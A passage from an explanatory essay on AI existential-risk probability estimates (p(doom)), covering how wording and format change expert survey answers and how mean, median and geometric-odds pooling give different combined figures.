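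The simulations also mix answers from people who may have very different views of the future. Someone who expects alignment to be hard may also expect a misaligned system to be hard to stop, but a simulation can combine this person's answer to the first question with an optimist's answer to the second. Carlsmith, who had tried a rough simulation himself, warned that this kind of sampling can miss such correlations. When people's answers are positively correlated, mixing them lowers the average result.

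### How precise the figures are

The two decimal places in 17.42% come from the arithmetic. Raising the weight on the superforecasters from 60% to 61% would lower the result by 0.4 percentage points, so even the first decimal place has no meaning.

Christiano's "half a significant figure" could mean that he can only distinguish values such as 1%, 3%, 10%, 30% and 100%, which are about evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. His 22% for AI takeover and his 46% for an irreversibly ruined future would then both round to 30%. He must still consider the ruined future more likely, because it includes every takeover. But if two people as imprecise as Christiano gave 22% and 46% for the same outcome, the difference would be too small to show that they disagree.

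A probability also doesn't show how easily the person who gave it would change it. Most people would give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads, and further study wouldn't change their answer. Someone might also give AI takeover a 50% chance because they have no idea, then change to 20% or 80% after a week of reading. One reader asked Christiano how far his probabilities would probably move, in either direction, if he reviewed all the public evidence and thought very hard. An answer would help readers tell whether a figure such as 22% is a considered estimate or a first guess.

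### Whether the numbers mean anything

The Cosmos Institute essay criticizes p(doom) for more than imprecision. It counts a probability as useful only if observations can correct it. If Graunt had doubled his estimate of child mortality, the parish registers would have shown the error. If an epidemiologist in early 2020 had put the death rate from COVID-19 ten times too high, hospital data would have shown the mistake. But if someone raises their p(doom) from 5% to 7.5% by switching to a different story about how AI causes a catastrophe, no observation will show that this was a mistake.

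The essay also addresses the defence that these figures are only rough heuristics. It argues that people who treat them that way should stop multiplying them by the value of humanity's future to decide where to spend money, and that figures used as serious inputs to policy should meet the same standards as other inputs. Governments prepare for pandemics without a single probability for the next one. They can fund several approaches at once, set limits for observable harms and start with measures that are easy to reverse.

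Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, applies a similar argument to Hubinger's "more than 10%". Gold accepts that probabilities can help technical people compare and update their beliefs. But Gold argues that the public will take a number from a senior Anthropic researcher as an expert estimate based on evidence, and that no field of study has a track record of predicting extinction by AI. Gold thinks researchers should explain how things could go wrong and leave out the number.

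In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to governments using such figures to justify restrictions. They argue that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If it wants to restrict the open release of AI models, for instance, it owes an explanation to the companies and users the restriction would burden, and a speculative probability isn't enough. They don't object to forecasting as an academic activity, and they think the forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers.

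Carlsmith accepts much of this. He described his numbers as unstable and subjective, and warned readers not to put much weight on them. He published them because readers would have learned even less about his beliefs from a phrase like "significant risk", and would have had less to disagree with. Because he gave numbers, Kokotajlo and the superforecasters could find the exact premises on which they differed from him.

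A chain of premises is also easier to correct than a bare percentage, because people can check some of the premises before any catastrophe. If Carlsmith's first premise turned out to be true, the risk based on his other inputs would be 7.9%. If the second also turned out to be true, it would be 9.9%. If nobody had been able to build the AI systems he describes by 2070, his estimate would fall to zero. These checks don't test the later premises, where most of the disagreement lies, so the Cosmos Institute's criticism still applies to them.

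It is harder to say how much one person's estimate should influence someone else's. Hinton lowered his from more than 50% to 10–20% because other people gave lower figures, which makes sense only if their opinions are evidence about the risk. If such estimates are not evidence, his own should not influence anyone else either. A more moderate view is that an estimate deserves about as much weight as the reasoning behind it. A percentage given without reasons would then provide very little evidence about the risk, even if it accurately described the speaker's belief.

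People also have to act without a reliable number. Carlsmith points out that anyone who cares about the future and can affect it is already betting on what will happen, whether or not they state a probability. A government that spends nothing on AI safety is acting as if the risk were too small to matter. For some decisions, a very rough estimate is good enough. If a precaution is worth taking whenever the risk is above 0.05%, someone who accepts Carlsmith's range of 0.1–40% should take it, wherever in that range the true risk lies. But that range is too wide to settle whether to take a much more expensive measure that makes sense only when the risk is above 20%.

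## What surveys show when the question is varied and when it is held fixed

A vague outcome, a missing deadline, an unstated condition or a different method could each explain why two people publish different probabilities. Researchers can measure the effect of the question by putting different questions to similar people. They can also put the same question to people who think differently, and any differences that remain are closer to real disagreement.

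### Four questions about one disaster

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the results of an October 2023 survey in which AI Impacts tested the effect of question wording. The 2,778 respondents had all published at one of six leading AI conferences and journals in the previous year. Each received one of three questions, chosen at random, about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Almost all of them also answered a question about the long-run impact of AI that outperforms humans at every task, dividing 100% among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad.

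| Question | Answers | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |
| The overall impact is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 9.0% | 5% |

The question about loss of control got the highest estimates, although it covers fewer causes than the general question about AI advances. One person giving both answers would be inconsistent, but no respondent saw more than one of the three extinction questions.

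The medians differ partly because most people answer in round numbers, so a median can jump straight from 5% to 10%. Of the researchers who answered the question about loss of control, 51.4% gave at least 10%. If two in every hundred had said 5% instead, the median would have been 5%, the same as for the other questions.

Still, the wording probably did affect the answers. The gap of 3.2 percentage points between the two means is about 2.7 times its standard error, and chance would produce a gap that large in fewer than one survey in a hundred. The same question also had the higher mean in 2022, at 20.5% compared with 15.7%, though only about 150 people answered each question that year.

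There are at least two plausible reasons. People tend to find a disaster more likely once they can imagine its cause, and "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" describes how things would go wrong, while "future AI advances" does not. Some respondents may also have assumed that humans would be unable to control AI and estimated only how likely this was to end in extinction. Their answers would then be conditional probabilities, which can be higher without contradiction than the unconditional probability of extinction from AI advances in general.

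Adding a 100-year deadline lowered the mean estimate, as it should, but only from 16.2% to 14.4%, and the median stayed at 5%. Respondents may have taken the deadline into account and expect nearly 90% of the risk to fall within the next century, or they may have answered the question about extinction and paid little attention to the date. The results don't show which explanation is correct.

The question about overall impact produced a mean of 9.0% for "extremely bad" outcomes, compared with 16.6% for the three extinction questions taken together. It should have been higher, because "extremely bad" outcomes include extinction and presumably other disasters, and respondents to this question had to assume that highly capable AI will exist. Nearly all the respondents were the same people, so random assignment can't explain the difference. A few may have thought that disempowerment would not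 be extremely bad. The format probably matters more, because respondents who have to divide 100% among good, neutral and bad outcomes are reminded of the other ways the future could turn out.

The two kinds of question also give different impressions of whether researchers became less worried. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes its questions as nearly identical to those of earlier years. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean probability of an extremely bad impact fell from 14% to 9%, while the mean for extinction or disempowerment from AI advances rose slightly, from 15.7% to 16.2%.

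Wording had a much larger effect on the dates in the same survey. Respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead, the date was 2116, although an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks. The way AI Impacts asked about the 2047 milestone also mattered. Researchers asked for the year in which the chance would reach 50% put it 17 years away, while those asked for a probability for each of several fixed years put it 34 years away. AI Impacts does not know which method is more accurate. Anyone who calculates a doom probability from expected arrival dates would carry this uncertainty into the result.

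### The defence of the 5% median

Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the main result is robust. AI Impacts randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of the question, and about 95% of respondents answered the version they were given. Critics noticed that only about a quarter of respondents answered the 100-year version and wrongly concluded that the rest had skipped it. The median answer to each version was 5% or 10%, so at least half of the researchers who answered each version put the risk at 5% or more.

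Grace adds that an answer to a narrower question sets a minimum for a wider one. If half of a random group put the chance of a disaster within 100 years at 5% or more, then half of all respondents should give at least 5% for the same disaster at any time. This holds if people answer consistently, but the answers about loss of control and overall impact show that respondents don't reliably do so. The argument doesn't need this step, though, because the group whose question had no deadline gave a median of 5%.

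The results could also be skewed if people who fear AI are more likely to take a survey about it. About 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took part. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk, and the median was also 5% among respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. This is good evidence that AI safety enthusiasts did not create the result.

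Some researchers don't respond because they dislike the survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to answer. He objected that many of them take an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective" and argued that such questions promote the idea that AI is an existential threat. A small informal poll suggested to Grace that such objections might account for about 10% of non-respondents, although she thinks that is too high. Even if it were right, and all of those non-respondents would have given very low answers, the true median would be at about the 45th percentile of the answers AI Impacts received, which is still 5%.

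Dietterich's point about perspective is harder to address with these data because all four questions mention extinction. Comparing them shows how answers differ when the cause, deadline or format changes, but not how researchers would have answered if nobody had suggested extinction to them.

Grace accepts that the experts' predictions are inconsistent and that it isn't clear which outcomes they have in mind. In written comments, some respondents mentioned disasters other than extinction, so she warns that shortening the result to a "risk of extinction" can be misleading. The 5% is best understood as evidence that concern is common among AI researchers. It is much weaker evidence that the typical researcher puts the risk at 5% rather than 2% or 10%.

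The 2023 answers may also no longer describe what researchers think. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys alone, the date by which respondents expected machines to outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but its FAQ lists the results only as "coming soon".

### Percentages and odds

The AI Impacts questions all ask for a percentage. The Forecasting Research Institute tested the effect of this format by asking college graduates about the risk of extinction from AI in two ways. Some gave a percentage. Others first read examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike, and then answered in the form "1 in X". According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, estimates from the second method were nearly six orders of magnitude lower. A drop of six orders of magnitude would turn 5% into 1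 in 20 million.

Differences in belief between two similar groups of graduates could not plausibly explain a gap this large. Many of them probably had no number in mind. They may have thought that extinction was possible but very unlikely, then looked for a number that sounded right in the format they were using. In a discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one reader pointed out that people mostly see odds for rare events such as lottery wins, and percentages for events that could go either way, such as elections. To that reader, 0.1% sounds low and 1 in 1,000 sounds high, although they are the same probability.

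Another reader thought the examples had a larger effect than the format and proposed a new experiment. One group would read the probabilities of rare events as percentages, such as 0.0003% for death by lightning. The other would read the probabilities of common events as odds, such as 1 in 6 for rolling a five. The original test changed the examples and the format together, so it doesn't show which lowered the answers.

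How far the result applies to experts is also uncertain. An institute staff member, writing in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on experts, because most already had considered views, and on superforecasters, because they are used to working with probabilities. The first reader agreed but said a smaller effect could still be enormous. If the format lowered experts' answers by a factor of 10,000, an expert group's 2% would become 1 in 500,000.

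Grace doubts that the AI Impacts respondents meant something tiny when they wrote 5%. If people really believed in a risk of 0.0001% and felt they had to enter a whole number, they would write 0% or 1%. This is a good argument against the idea that respondents rounded a precise belief, but they may have had no precise belief to round. Grace also notes that researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave figures similar to or slightly higher than those of researchers who had not, whereas more thought should lead someone who had misjudged the scale to correct the mistake. This suggests that respondents had not misjudged it, although people who find AI alarming are also more likely to think about it a lot. Grace knows of only one such experiment, and even if others replicate it, the lower answers won't necessarily be more accurate.

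The experiment shows that a poll of the general public can't establish how large people think the risk is. Such a poll may still show whether they worry more about AI than about asteroids, if both questions use the same format.

### An audience at Harvard

In March 2026, Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin. They surveyed the audience before and after the event, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports the results for the 89 people who answered both times. Before the talk, their median answer was in the 40–60% range, which looks about ten times as high as the 5% median for the corresponding AI Impacts question.

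The two surveys differed in most respects, most obviously in who answered. AI Impacts wrote to every researcher it could find from its six venues, while the Harvard survey's respondents had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title. About half of the Harvard respondents worked outside universities, 13 were retired, and only ten described their knowledge of the arguments as expert level. The Harvard survey also came more than two years later, after a period of rapid progress in AI.

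The question also differed, because Kestin and Soares asked people to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention" and AI Impacts did not. This condition alone could make a large difference. Christiano's probability of takeover by the systems people build rose from 15% to 50% when he assumed that nobody tried to prevent it. If the Harvard audience expected prevention to be equally effective, their 50% would correspond to an unconditional probability of about 15%. But Kestin and Soares's assumption is milder than Christiano's, since companies could still work on safety themselves, so the true adjustment is probably smaller.

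The answer options may also have raised the figures. AI Impacts let researchers enter any number, while the Harvard survey offered seven ranges. Five of these were above 20%, and the middle one was labelled "roughly a coin flip". Someone with no idea might well choose the middle, and before the talk only 17% of respondents were very or completely confident in their answer. At the low end, people who thought the risk was one in a million had to choose the same option as people who thought it was 4%.

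Another question allows a cleaner comparison. It asked whether people agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, in the exact words of a statement that many AI researchers and executives signed in 2023. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. The wording was the same each time, so it can't explain these differences. Opinion may have changed between surveys, but the gap between the audience and the undergraduates is so large that a good part of it must be due to the kind of people who came to the event. That presumably also made the audience's probabilities higher than other people's would have been.

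Kestin and Soares asked the same people the same question again after the event. The median rose to the 60–80% range, and the mean, calculated from the midpoints of the ranges, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their answer, six lowered it and 54 kept it. The ten self-described experts were the only group in which nobody raised their answer. Some people may have felt they ought to agree with the speaker, though the poll was anonymous. Either way, the question was the same, so the change came from the respondents. The change was small compared with the gap between this audience and the AI researchers.

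### Experts and superforecasters in the same tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute fixed the question more carefully in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts in fields such as AI, biology and nuclear weapons. All gave probabilities for the same defined outcomes by the same deadlines, explained their reasoning and tried to persuade one another, and those who succeeded earned money. The superforecasters' and experts' median probabilities for 2100 were still far apart.

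| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 2.2 |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% (AI experts) | 0.38% | 8 |

Differences in outcome or date cannot explain this gap. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the two groups differed by more percentage points on AI than on any other risk, and were closest on nuclear war. Few people changed their minds, even among the most active.

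The disagreement may come mainly from how people judge catastrophic risks in general, rather than from their views about AI. People who gave higher probabilities for disasters caused by AI also tended to give higher ones for pandemics and nuclear weapons, and arguments about how AI systems behave would not explain that pattern. Some participants may find catastrophes more plausible, or be more willing to trust arguments about events that have never happened. The participants most and least worried about AI also agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-term indicators, so events in the next few years are unlikely to settle the disagreement.

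The tournament doesn't show how far apart experts and superforecasters are in general. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where many people worry about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts also dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One reader of the announcement suggested that experts who join and finish such an unusual project may be more open than their colleagues to unusual beliefs, including that AI could kill everyone.

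Participants described some practical problems with the written debate. One recalled that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, by which time the details of the question were hard to remember. Another thought that strong team identities had made people stubborn. Others would have preferred live calls or smaller teams. The disagreement survived a few months of debate, but that is weaker evidence that argument has no effect on these forecasts if many participants barely read each other's notes.

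### A larger gap that narrows

The institute's adversarial collaboration, the study of 22 people described earlier, gave participants a better chance to narrow their disagreement. The worried participants were all experts in relevant fields, and the sceptics were mostly superforecasters. They worked together to find the questions that divided them. By the end, neither group had moved much towards the other. The worried group's median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%, a 167-fold difference on a question with a precise outcome and deadline.

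The participants also looked for cruxes, events before 2030 that would change their minds about the risk by 2100. They expected one of the best cruxes to close only about 5% of the gap, or roughly one percentage point out of twenty. If they are right, most of this disagreement will remain in 2030.

The institute also asked about a broader set of harms over the next thousand years, including extinction, a major fall in population and very low self-reported wellbeing. The worried group's median was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. The gap in percentage points was half what it had been on the earlier question, and the larger figure was only a third higher than the smaller one.

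Extending the earlier forecasts at a constant rate would not have produced this result. The sceptics' 0.12% by 2100 would grow to only about 1.5% in a thousand years, and the worried group's 20% to about 94%. The sceptics therefore seem to expect most of the danger after 2100, or from harms less extreme than an existential catastrophe. The worried group seem to think that if humanity gets through the next few decades, it will probably be safe from AI for a long time.

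The outcome and the horizon changed together, so it's hard to know which brought the groups closer. The sceptics' 1% for the death of more than 60% of humans helps a little, because that question broadened the outcome but kept the deadline of 2100. The rest of the increase to 30% must come from the longer horizon, the other harms on the list, or both. The narrower gap shows that the sceptics don't consider advanced AI harmless, but two people who both say 30% may still expect different harms in different centuries.

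The 167-fold gap shows that informed people can disagree this much about one well-defined question even after working on it together. It doesn't measure how much experts usually disagree, because all 22 participants had joined a study designed around their disagreement.

### Beliefs behind the disagreement

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field looked for the beliefs that lead people to different conclusions. Field emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, and 111 replied. Most respondents were academic researchers, and about a tenth worked on AI safety. They rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale and reported how well they knew various technical concepts.

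Respondents' answers formed two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future AI systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn off a system that behaves badly, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. The other group saw AI as an uncontrollable agent and expected sufficiently advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control. The two groups disagree about what kind of thing advanced AI will be, and defining "doom" would not resolve that disagreement.

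The professions disagreed most about the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated. On the five-point scale, AI safety researchers rated it 1.6 on average, academics 3.3 and people in industry 3.6. Safety researchers rated the claim that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI 1.3, and academics rated it 2.9. The groups agreed more about what to do. About 77% of all respondents thought that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17% thought that safety work often wastes time, so an expert who thinks the risk is overstated may still want people to work on it.

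Field also found that the least worried respondents knew least about AI safety. Across the whole sample, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. Field concludes that better explanations of such concepts should come first in communication about AI safety.

The evidence for this is fairly weak. Learning about AI safety might make people worried, but worried people are also more likely to learn about it. Most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge. They would be the most familiar with these concepts and the most worried, so even ten of them could create much of the correlation in a sample of 111. In the far larger AI Impacts survey, researchers who had thought very little about the subject gave the same median as everyone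 else.

Unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) is based on interviews with 25 researchers, recruited from leading AI companies and from people who had published work on how AI could improve itself. These researchers know the subject well, yet they disagreed about how dangerous such a process would be, when it might start and whether it could lead to an intelligence explosion.

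The wording of Field's statements is also ambiguous. A respondent who agrees that catastrophic risks are "generally overstated" might be thinking of newspaper headlines, a colleague's 20% or Yudkowsky's near-certainty, so two people who both put the risk at 5% could give opposite answers. The survey is therefore more useful for showing which beliefs go together than for measuring how much experts disagree about the probability of disaster.

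### How much the question explains

The wording of the three AI Impacts extinction questions accounts for only about 0.6% of the variance in the answers (their average squared distance from the mean), as estimated from the means and standard deviations in the survey paper. The rest is variation among people who read the same question. Among people who answered the general question, the standard deviation was 23 percentage points, while the largest difference between the means of any two groups was 5 points.

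The remaining 99.4% is not all disagreement about AI. Respondents could have read "severe disempowerment" in different ways, chosen different deadlines when the question gave none, and assumed different amounts of regulation. The survey can't separate these differences from disagreement about AI because each person answered only one version of the question. A better test would ask everyone about several precisely defined outcomes and dates.

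The tournament and the adversarial collaboration came closer to such a test, and large gaps remained. AI experts and superforecasters differed eightfold in the tournament, and the two groups in the collaboration differed 167-fold. Ambiguous wording cannot explain gaps this large, so at least some of the spread in published figures would remain if everyone answered the same question. For members of the public, who may never have thought about the subject, the format alone can change the answer by more than any known disagreement among experts.

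But the questions behind published figures differ by far more than the small wording changes that AI Impacts tried. They can differ in outcome, period and assumptions all at once. In the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, the assumed speed of AI progress alone changed the median by a factor of five. The change was even larger among the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration, whose median rose from 0.12% to 30%, a factor of 250, when the institute asked about a wider range of harms over a thousand years. That is larger than the gap between them and the worried group on the original question. If a newspaper printed one sceptic's 0.12% next to another's 30% and called both p(doom), the two would seem to disagree sharply even if they held the same views.

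## Why averaging the figures misleads

Averaging conflicting figures misleads when they are probabilities of different events. Suppose Gwen gives a 4% chance that AI kills everyone by 2036, and Hugo gives a 60% chance that humans will at some point lose control for good if somebody builds superintelligence. The mean is 32%, but this is not the probability of extinction by 2036, of disempowerment, or of any other event.

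The average of a mixed list also depends on how many people answered each question. Suppose ten people would all answer 4% to Gwen's question and 60% to Hugo's, but each answers only one. The mean is about 21% if three of them answer Hugo's and about 43% if seven do. If a newspaper printed the first average one year and the second the next, fear would seem to have doubled, although nobody had changed their mind.

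### Three ways to combine five answers

Even when people answer the same precise question, the combined figure depends on the method used to combine their answers. Suppose five people give 0.1%, 5%, 10%, 50% and 95% for the same outcome, deadline and conditions. The mean is about 32%, the median is 10%, and the geometric mean of their odds converts to about 14%.

Taking the mean of the five probabilities is a form of what statisticians call linear pooling. They sometimes give more weight to people they consider more competent. The unweighted mean suits a reader who thinks one of the five is right but has no idea which.

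The median is the middle answer. It doesn't depend on how far away the other answers are, so it suits a reader who suspects that some of them are careless or dishonest. The person who believes 50% could push the mean up to 40% by claiming to believe 90%, but the median would stay at 10%. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) finds that the median performs better overall than averaging. One drawback of the median is that people with extreme answers have little influence even if they know the most.

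The geometric mean of odds starts by converting each probability p into odds, o = p / (1 − p), so that 50% becomes 1 and 10% becomes 1/9. The pooled odds O and the pooled probability P are then

O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n),

P = O / (1 + O).

This method is also called logarithmic pooling, because it amounts to averaging the logarithms of the odds. Evidence multiplies a person's odds, so *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) interprets the method as averaging the strength of people's evidence. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) points out that, unlike linear pooling, the method gives real weight to experts' very low probabilities. It therefore suits a reader who thinks someone who says 0.1% instead of 5% has a good reason for the difference.

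| Five estimates | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds, as a probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 5%, 10%, 50%, 95% | 32.0% | 10% | 13.9% |
| the 0.1% becomes 0.001% | 32.0% | 10% | 6.1% |
| the 10% becomes 40% | 38.0% | 40% | 18.8% |
| the 95% becomes 99% | 32.8% | 10% | 18.4% |

If the lowest answer were 0%, the logarithmic pool would be zero, whatever the other four answers were. If another person also said 100%, the formula would be undefined. Published p(doom) figures include 0%, so anyone who pools them this way has to drop or adjust some of them. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the forecasting team Samotsvety trims the extremes before it takes the geometric mean of odds. Removing the lowest and highest of the original five answers gives a result of about 15%.

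### The arguments for linear and logarithmic pooling

*Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) reviews the main argument for linear pooling, which starts from two requirements. The pooled probability of an event should depend only on people's probabilities for that event, and if everyone assigns the same probabilities, the pooled probabilities should match them. When there are at least three possible outcomes, only linear pooling meets both.

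One practical benefit is that linear pools add up. In this example, two people divide doom into extinction and disempowerment with survivors:

| | Extinction | Disempowerment with survivors | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 1% | 9% | 10% |
| Second person | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| Linear pool | 20.5% | 9.5% | 30% |
| Logarithmic pool of each column | 7.6% | 9.5% | 25% |

The two separate logarithmic pools add up to about 17%, not 25%. Pooling extinction, disempowerment and neither, then rescaling the three results to total 100%, gives 19% for doom. The logarithmic result therefore depends on whether a survey asks about doom as a whole or in parts. Medians have a similar problem. If one person gives extinction 10% and disempowerment 0%, a second gives the reverse, and a third gives both 0%, the median is 0% for each outcome but 10% for the two combined.

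The main argument for logarithmic pooling is that it gives the same result whether probabilities are combined before or after taking account of new evidence. Suppose the same two people, who give doom 10% and 50%, learn that an AI system has tried to escape from its developer. Both think this is nine times as likely in a world headed for doom as in one that isn't, so they raise their probabilities to 50% and 90%. The mean of their new probabilities is 70%. But averaging the old probabilities first, to 30%, and then updating on the same evidence gives 79%. Logarithmic pooling gives 75% in either order.

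Statisticians call this property external Bayesianity. Dietrich and List explain that without it, somebody could manipulate a group's conclusion by choosing when to release information. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) notes that no formula can have this property and also add up as linear pools do, except one that simply adopts one person's probabilities and ignores everyone else's. The paper also mentions critics who think neither property is essential, because a group's pooled view need not behave like one person's beliefs.

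Which method gets closer to the truth depends on the evidence behind the numbers. In *Geometric Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg imagine two people with the same initial beliefs about a coin that will be tossed twice. One sees the first toss land heads, and the other sees the second land tails. Their combined evidence makes heads then tails certain. Logarithmic pooling of their probabilities for the four possible sequences gives that sequence a probability of 1, while linear pooling gives it only one-third. In *Support for Geometric Pooling*, Baccelli and Stewart (2023) show more generally that logarithmic pooling can match proper updating on everyone's evidence when people start from the same beliefs, which linear pooling can do only in trivial cases.

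Pettigrew and Weisberg object that asking another person what they saw is easier than learning their probability for every possible sequence of tosses. They also show that linear pooling, which averages the probabilities, works well for simple predictions of the next toss. If one person has seen 10 heads in 100 tosses and another has seen 50 heads in a different 100, their combined record is 60 heads in 200, or 30%. This is the mean of 10% and 50%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives 25%. A p(doom) is also a simple prediction, but nobody has a count of tosses to compare it with, so the coin examples can't settle which method suits it.

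### Averaging the steps or the totals

Some surveys ask for the probability of each step towards doom. Irene and Jonas both ignore the risk without superintelligence:

| | Somebody builds superintelligence | Doom if so | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irene | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Jonas | 20% | 80% | 16% |
| Mean | 55% | 45% | 12.5% |

The mean of their totals is 12.5%. But multiplying the mean answers for the two steps, 55% and 45%, gives about 25%, which is higher than either of their totals. The two methods are related by the formula

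mean of products = product of means + covariance.

The covariance is negative here because the person who thinks superintelligence is more likely also thinks it is less dangerous. If Irene had given 90% and 80%, and Jonas 20% and 10%, the mean of their totals would have been 37%, while the product of the means would still have been about 25%.

The error comes from averaging the conditional probabilities as if both people considered the condition equally likely. Each person's answer should count in proportion to the probability they give to superintelligence:

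(0.9 × 10% + 0.2 × 80%) / (0.9 + 0.2) = 22.7%.

Multiplying 22.7% by 55% gives the correct mean of 12.5%. A reader who has only the published average for each step can't make this correction. Multiplying medians is no safer, which may partly explain why the superforecasters' medians for Carlsmith's six premises multiplied to only a fifth of their direct answer.

Even a correct average can leave out information a decision maker needs. Harford retells the story of a computer manufacturer whose planners forecast total demand for computing power but neglected what form the computers would take. They could have forecast the total accurately and still not foreseen laptops. Similarly, the 12.5% average doesn't show which policy would help. Making superintelligence ten percentage points less likely would cut Irene's total by one point and Jonas's by eight. Making superintelligence ten points safer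 would cut hers by nine and his by two.

### Double counting

Doom forecasters read one another's work, so an average of their figures may count the same opinion several times. Suppose a famous researcher's own reasoning leads to 40%, while nine colleagues, each working alone, would arrive at 4%. The mean is 7.6%. If each colleague then moves halfway towards the famous researcher, they report 22% and the mean rises to 23.8%. The famous researcher's opinion now has 55% of the weight in the average instead of 10%, although nobody has any new evidence about AI itself.

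The reported answers also range from 22% to 40%, rather than from 4% to 40%, which looks like an emerging consensus. If everyone had moved halfway towards the group's average, the mean would have stayed at 7.6%, but the range would still have shrunk. A pooled estimate would therefore be better based on independent impressions, which people form before adjusting for others' views, such as Hinton's figure of more than 50% rather than his 10–20%.

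Published averages can also influence later forecasts. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament rewarded people for predicting one another's long-range forecasts. If the institute repeated the tournament, participants could start from the published medians and adjust them slightly, which might bring their answers closer together without any new evidence. AIRO's models may find the same medians in their web searches.

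People who never discuss their estimates can still rely on the same evidence. Dietrich and List distinguish between shared and private information, and the distinction can greatly change the pooled answer. Suppose evidence moves two researchers from 1% to 10%, which multiplies each one's odds by 11. If both read the same paper, the pooled answer should stay at 10%. If each ran a separate experiment that the other hasn't heard about, pooling should multiply the odds by 11 twice, which gives 55%. Averaging gives 10% in both cases. Most published doom figures are probably closer to the first case, because they draw on a small number of well-known arguments, but an employee of an AI company may have evidence that outsiders lack.

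### Who gets asked

No pooling formula can account for the views of people who weren't asked. Suppose 900 of a field's 1,000 researchers would say 1% and the other 100 would say 50%. The mean across the field is 5.9%. If journalists find the worried researchers more interesting, and a list ends up with 20 people from each group, the list's mean is 25.5%. A list that favours people famous for dismissing the risk can mislead in the other direction.

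Shendruk prints a table of five well-known people's figures:

- Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI: more than 0%
- Dario Amodei: 10–25%
- Elon Musk: 10–30%
- Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety: more than 80%
- Eliezer Yudkowsky: more than 95%

Shendruk includes the table to show how widely the numbers vary, and doesn't average them. Their mean could be anywhere from about 39% to about 71%, mainly because "more than 0%" could mean almost any probability. Even an exact mean would reflect the views of only three heads of AI companies and two people known for warning about AI.

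Surveys of whole professions reduce this problem, but people's beliefs about AI can also affect which profession they join. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and that the forecasting community overlaps with the effective altruism movement. They expect both to push the estimates up. They leave out reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they think people who call for restrictions on AI should have to justify high figures. Selection could also lower the estimates, since someone who expects AI to kill everyone may refuse to build it.

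### When an average is defensible

An average is defensible if everyone answered the same precise question, the organisers decided whom to ask before seeing any answers, and they report the spread. The organisers should also choose the pooling method in advance, because the five answers above could produce a headline figure of 10% or 32%, depending on the method.

In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median probability for extinction caused by AI was 3%, but a quarter of them gave 0.25% or less and a quarter gave 12% or more, according to Narayanan and Kapoor. Three quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less. A single average for everyone would hide both the disagreement among the experts and the difference between the two groups.

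The organisers should also explain what the average is for. Dietrich and List argue that linear pooling can be justified as a fair way to represent people's opinions, but not as the best way to combine their evidence. A median of 3% describes the opinions of the experts who took part, whatever the true risk is. To treat it as the probability of extinction, readers also have to believe that those opinions are good evidence about the risk.

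### Whether pooling improves a guess

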